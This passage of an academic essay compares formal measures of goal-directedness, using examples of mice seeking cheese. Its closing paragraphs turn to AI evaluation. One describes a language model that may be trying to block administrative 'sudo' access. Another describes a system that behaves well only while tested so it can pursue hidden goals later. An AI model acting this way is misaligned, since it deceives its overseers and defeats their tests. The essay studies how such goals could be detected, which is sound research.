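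The avoider and the misled seeker are harder to separate, because they make the same move in every trial. Both score −0.69 under MacDermott and colleagues' optional rule, which makes the score negative for policies that do worse than chance. If somebody removed the pipe, the seeker would find the cheese every time, while an avoider with an ordinary sense of smell would keep missing it. But an observer who doesn't know about the pipe has no reason to try this.

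### Persistence, plasticity and error correction

The table below shows which of the older intuitions affect each of five modern measures. "Partly" means the answer depends on the observer's choice of trials or hypotheses, or that the measure uses the intuition in a changed form.

| Intuition | MEG | Orseau and colleagues | Optimization power | Flint's definition | Lee and McShea's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
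| Persistence | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Plasticity | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Error correction | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Common cause of response and circumstances | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| Internal energy source | No | No | No | No | No |
| False belief | No | In theory | No | No | No |
| Rationality | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Economy of prediction | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No |
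| Trying without succeeding | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Flint's definition requires a system to reach its targets from many starting points and despite disturbances, so it keeps plasticity and persistence. The example of the mouse that always goes right shows that the behavioural-fit measures keep both properties only if the trials vary enough. Optimization power depends only on the final outcome, not on how the system reached it.

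In real experiments too, an agent can make better moves but reach the goal less often. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key on one of two equally good routes, the share of a language model's moves that were optimal rose from 74.3 to 76.0 per cent, but the share of runs that reached the goal fell from 75.5 to 71.4 per cent. With only 100 pairs of runs, these differences could easily be due to chance.

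None of the five measures requires negative feedback. The mice in our example each make one move and can't correct it, yet the tracker gets the highest possible score on both measures. This improves on the 1943 paper, in which the snake's rapid strike was an awkward exception. But feedback also explained one kind of failure that some outcome measures misclassify.

The earlier machine moves towards a lamp by 2.5 times its distance from it, so it overshoots further each time and no move brings it closer. If random moves would bring it closer half the time, Lee and McShea's formula gives it a persistence of (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1, the same as a machine that always moves away from the lamp.

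MEG gives a better answer here. Suppose the machine can choose only its direction, and the utility function favours being near the lamp. Each move towards the lamp multiplies the machine's distance from it by 1.5, but a move away would multiply that distance by 3.5. The hypothesis that the machine wants to be near the lamp therefore predicts every move, and the MEG score is the full 0.69 per move, with a positive β. If the machine could also choose a shorter step, its long steps would count as mistakes and the score could be lower.

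In this case, a measure based on Dennett's idea preserves an example from Rosenblueth and colleagues better than a measure based on Nagel's does.

### Common causes and energy

Sommerhoff's directive correlation requires that a common cause vary both the response and the circumstances, and that mismatched responses fail. Here the common cause is whatever determines which side the cheese is on. The tracker meets both conditions. The mouse that always goes right doesn't meet the first, because its response never varies, and the mouse on the moving floor doesn't meet the second, because no response fails.

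When the cheese is on either side equally often, MEG agrees with Sommerhoff about all three, giving the tracker a positive score and the others zero. The success rate seems closer to Sommerhoff's idea of a system that holds an outcome constant, but it gives the mouse on the floor 100 per cent. MEG doesn't require the circumstances to vary, though. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 without any directive correlation.

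Sommerhoff's definition has the same difficulty as MEG with the last two mice. The avoider and the misled seeker both adjust their moves to the cheese's position so that they always miss it. If missing the cheese is taken as the outcome, they show directive correlation equally well.

The moving floor carries the mouse to the cheese, so the mouse's journey would be passive in the 1943 classification. None of the five modern measures requires behavior to be active. *The ground of optimization* even counts a ball rolling into a valley as a weak case of optimization.

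Flint discusses energy for a different reason, which is that any closed system eventually runs down, so strictly none keeps tending towards its targets forever. He suggests either assuming a power source outside the system or asking only what the system tends towards up to some time limit. The first suggestion is almost the opposite of the 1943 condition, which required the energy to come from the object itself.

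That condition excluded too much. A hawk soaring on the wind in search of mice would count as passive, and so not purposeful. For the moving floor, we need to know which part of the system is responsible for the result, and the source of the energy is only a rough guide to this.

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, separate goal-directedness from agency. They argue that fields outside a thing direct it towards its goal, while its degree of agency depends on how many fields are inside it and how deeply they are nested. On this view, the floor could make the mouse's journey goal-directed without making the mouse any more of an agent.

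### False beliefs and rationality

Dennett ascribed beliefs and desires together, so he could say that a mouse misled by a smell wants cheese and falsely believes the cheese is where the smell is. MEG does not allow this explanation, because it predicts the mouse's moves from their actual effects.

MEG does allow for ignorance. Suppose again that the cheese is on the right in 80 per cent of trials and the mouse always goes right. If the mouse can see the cheese, going right is a mistake whenever the cheese is on the left, and its score is 0.19. If it can neither see nor smell the cheese, going right is always its best choice, and its score is 0.69.

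But MEG assumes that the mouse knows the odds and what its observations mean. When the smell is reversed, the forecast is therefore for a mouse that knows about the pipe. Such a mouse would indeed be avoiding the cheese if it still followed the smell.

Orseau and colleagues' measure is an exception among the behavioural-fit measures, because its agents may have an imperfect model of their environment and revise it by Bayes' rule. Suppose the mouse thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that the smell is on the cheese's side in 80 per cent of trials, rather than on the opposite side in 80 per cent. Each time it follows the smell and finds nothing, it divides these odds by four, so they fall to 2.25 to 1 and then to 0.56 to 1.

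After two failures, this mouse should move away from the smell, and it will find the cheese on the third trial. A mouse that wants to avoid cheese and has an ordinary sense of smell has no reason to change its behaviour. So if the seeker can learn, we can tell the two mice apart without discovering the pipe. But Orseau and colleagues calculated each agent's best moves from the real layout of the grid in their experiments, so they did not test whether their method could recognise a false belief.

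Everitt and colleagues' score, which compares what a system achieves with what its abilities should allow, can also separate the two mice in principle. Suppose we could ask each mouse where the cheese is. The avoider would tell us correctly, so full use of its abilities would give it a success rate of 1. The misled seeker would always be wrong, so full use of its abilities would give it a success rate of 0. Random moves succeed half the time, and the formula gives

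avoider: (0 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = −1

misled seeker: (0 − 0.5)/(0 − 0.5) = 1

The seeker gets the maximum score because it does as well as its mistaken belief allows. This result depends on the avoider truthfully reporting where it believes the cheese is.

Another approach is to look for beliefs inside the system, as Arghal and colleagues did with their language model. They cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between a system's internal model and its real surroundings strictly limit what we can infer about its goals from its behaviour. If so, better statistics on the same moves won't always be enough to identify the system's goals.

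Behavioural-fit measures keep Dennett's assumption of rationality, but in a narrower form. Dennett expected a rational system to have beliefs and desires that suited its situation, and to act on them. MEG measures only how well the system's moves fit a particular utility function, so a mouse that starves itself by avoiding all food can get the maximum score. Outcome measures mostly drop the assumption, so they can score a ball in a valley as easily as a mouse.

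### Economy of prediction

Dennett's observer takes the intentional stance partly to save work. MEG keeps predictive accuracy as a criterion, but doesn't lower a system's score when its goal is complicated. MacDermott and colleagues mention such a penalty as an alternative to their own safeguard, which lets the observer exclude the system's actions from the variables that its goal may concern.

Calculating MEG may also take much more work than predicting a mouse in the ordinary way. An observer has to run different policies in the mouse's environment, so a recording of its moves is not enough.

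Orseau and colleagues keep more of this intuition, because they can give less weight to longer descriptions. They treat a thermostat as a borderline case, since its two descriptions are about equally simple.

In the other family, *Measuring Optimization Power* is a partial exception, because Yudkowsky used description length to decide whether to assume an optimizer exists, but not to calculate its power.

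Yudkowsky's formula for optimization power also doesn't settle how to treat the moving floor. If we count getting the cheese and missing it as two equally likely outcomes, any mouse on the floor scores 1 bit. But Yudkowsky also described the score as how improbable the result would be without optimization. By that description, if we treat the floor as part of the background, the mouse was certain to get the cheese and scores 0 bits. We can credit the floor itself only if we count it as part of the optimizer.

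### Trying without succeeding

Rajcic and Søgaard want a measure to distinguish having a goal from being able to reach it. The moving floor produces success without effort, and the reversed smell makes a real effort fail. Tugby points out that philosophers have met both problems when trying to define dispositions such as fragility.

Defining a fragile thing as something that would break if you struck it also covers some things that aren't fragile. The philosopher David Lewis imagined a foam dish that isn't fragile but makes such an annoying noise when struck that somebody nearby rips it apart. The dish would break if you struck it, just as a mouse on the moving floor gets the cheese if it moves. Tugby calls such cases mimicry.

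Tugby calls the opposite case an antidote. A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent one by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium itself. The reversed smell is similar, because the mouse still seeks cheese but something outside the mouse prevents it from succeeding.

A test can also destroy the goal it is supposed to reveal. Tugby cites Nissen's example of a person who really wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. An experimenter who tested this person's persistence by fitting a bigger lock would conclude that the person never had the goal. A behavioural-fit measure could still use the person's walk to the door as evidence.

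Under Lee and McShea's persistence score, an animal can likewise get credit for approaching a goal it never reaches, which is unusual for an outcome measure. The dog shut in a cave would still get no credit for pawing, because pawing brings it no closer to anything outside.

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that Everitt and colleagues' method might in theory handle a stone that craves cheese, because it takes ability into account. But the stone's actual result, its random result and the best result it could achieve are all the same, so the formula gives 0/0. For a mouse on the moving floor, it gives (1 − 1)/(1 − 1), which is also undefined. That seems right, because the result gives us no information about what the mouse wants. MEG gives zero, which is easier to misread as evidence that the mouse wants nothing.

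### What the citations show

MEG and Sommerhoff's definition agree about several of the mice, but that doesn't show that one came from the other. The clearest evidence of influence is for Dennett's influence on the behavioural-fit measures. Orseau and colleagues quote his definitions of the physical and intentional stances and borrow his examples of a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing computer. Their paper also grew out of discussions at a 2016 workshop on mathematical and philosophical ideas of agency, so they probably didn't add the philosophy after finishing the mathematics.

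MEG takes its soft-optimal policies from Ziebart and Jaynes, whose methods MacDermott and colleagues openly adapt, but the question it addresses comes from Dennett. Inverse reinforcement learning is used to infer which goal a system is pursuing, whereas MEG measures how useful it is to suppose that the system has a goal at all. MacDermott and colleagues credit Dennett with this idea when they explain their definition.

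Citations show that cybernetics influenced some outcome measures. Lee and McShea cite Nagel and Sommerhoff for the two properties they measure, and citations also connect Sommerhoff, through Ashby, to the later work on good regulators. We have no such evidence for Flint's definition, though it resembles the older accounts.

Yudkowsky's score is an outcome measure, but the clearest trace of an older philosopher in his post is Dennett's phrase "intentional stance". The score also resembles Ashby's counting of outcomes, but that resemblance is weaker evidence of a link to cybernetics than the phrase is of a link to Dennett, even if Yudkowsky picked up the phrase second-hand.

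Several later authors draw on both lines. Kenton and colleagues discuss cybernetics and take from Dennett the idea that agents act for reasons, while Virgo and colleagues use Ashby and Dennett. Miehling and colleagues cite the 1943 paper, Dennett, and Kenton and colleagues in the same discussion of agency. They build their definition on Kenton and colleagues' work but cite the 1943 paper only in passing, for features that their kind of agency shares with human agency. Their definition even excludes the thermostat, a standard example of negative feedback.

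Persistence can also come into a test from other sources. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test of intentionality that Chiappetta and Mahari based on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. A system scores 0 for purpose if its behaviour is purely reactive and 3 if it keeps to long-term plans under mild disturbance. The top score resembles Nagel's persistence, but a court could have its own reasons for asking whether somebody stuck to a plan.

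### When a loss matters

One could object that a measure need not preserve the intuitions behind it. A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one from the same drawer, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both, and we don't think its reading leaves out anything important about temperature. Flint could similarly defend including things without intentions in his definition, because he counts a tree as an optimizing system but not as a goal-directed agent.

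This is a good reply when the old intuition was mistaken or when we want to know something else. We lose little by no longer requiring an internal energy source, and we can then count a soaring hawk as goal-directed. Someone who only wants to know whether the cheese will be gone by morning can use the success rate, whether the mouse or the floor is responsible.

Losing a distinction matters when we use a score to draw a conclusion that depends on that distinction. The avoider and the misled seeker are equally harmless to the cheese while the pipe is in place. But to know whether the cheese will still be safe after somebody repairs the pipe, we need to know whether the mouse is an avoider or a misled seeker.

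Rajcic and Søgaard give a computer version of the mouse example, in which a language model may be trying to block "sudo" access (full administrative control of a machine). Suppose a model tries to do this in every test but always changes the settings on the wrong server. Its success rate is correctly measured as 0. But if it fails only because it has the wrong address, somebody could make it dangerous by correcting the address. A tester who concluded from its failure that it had no such goal would miss this danger.

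Arghal and colleagues also warn about the opposite case, in which a system with unwanted goals behaves well during a test because this helps it pursue them later. Its behaviour could fit the wanted goal perfectly and reach every wanted outcome, so both families would give it a high score for a goal it doesn't have. An observer using Dennett's approach could at least describe the problem, by supposing that the system has another goal and believes it is being tested. To check this, the observer would have to change what the system believes about the test and see whether its behaviour changes.
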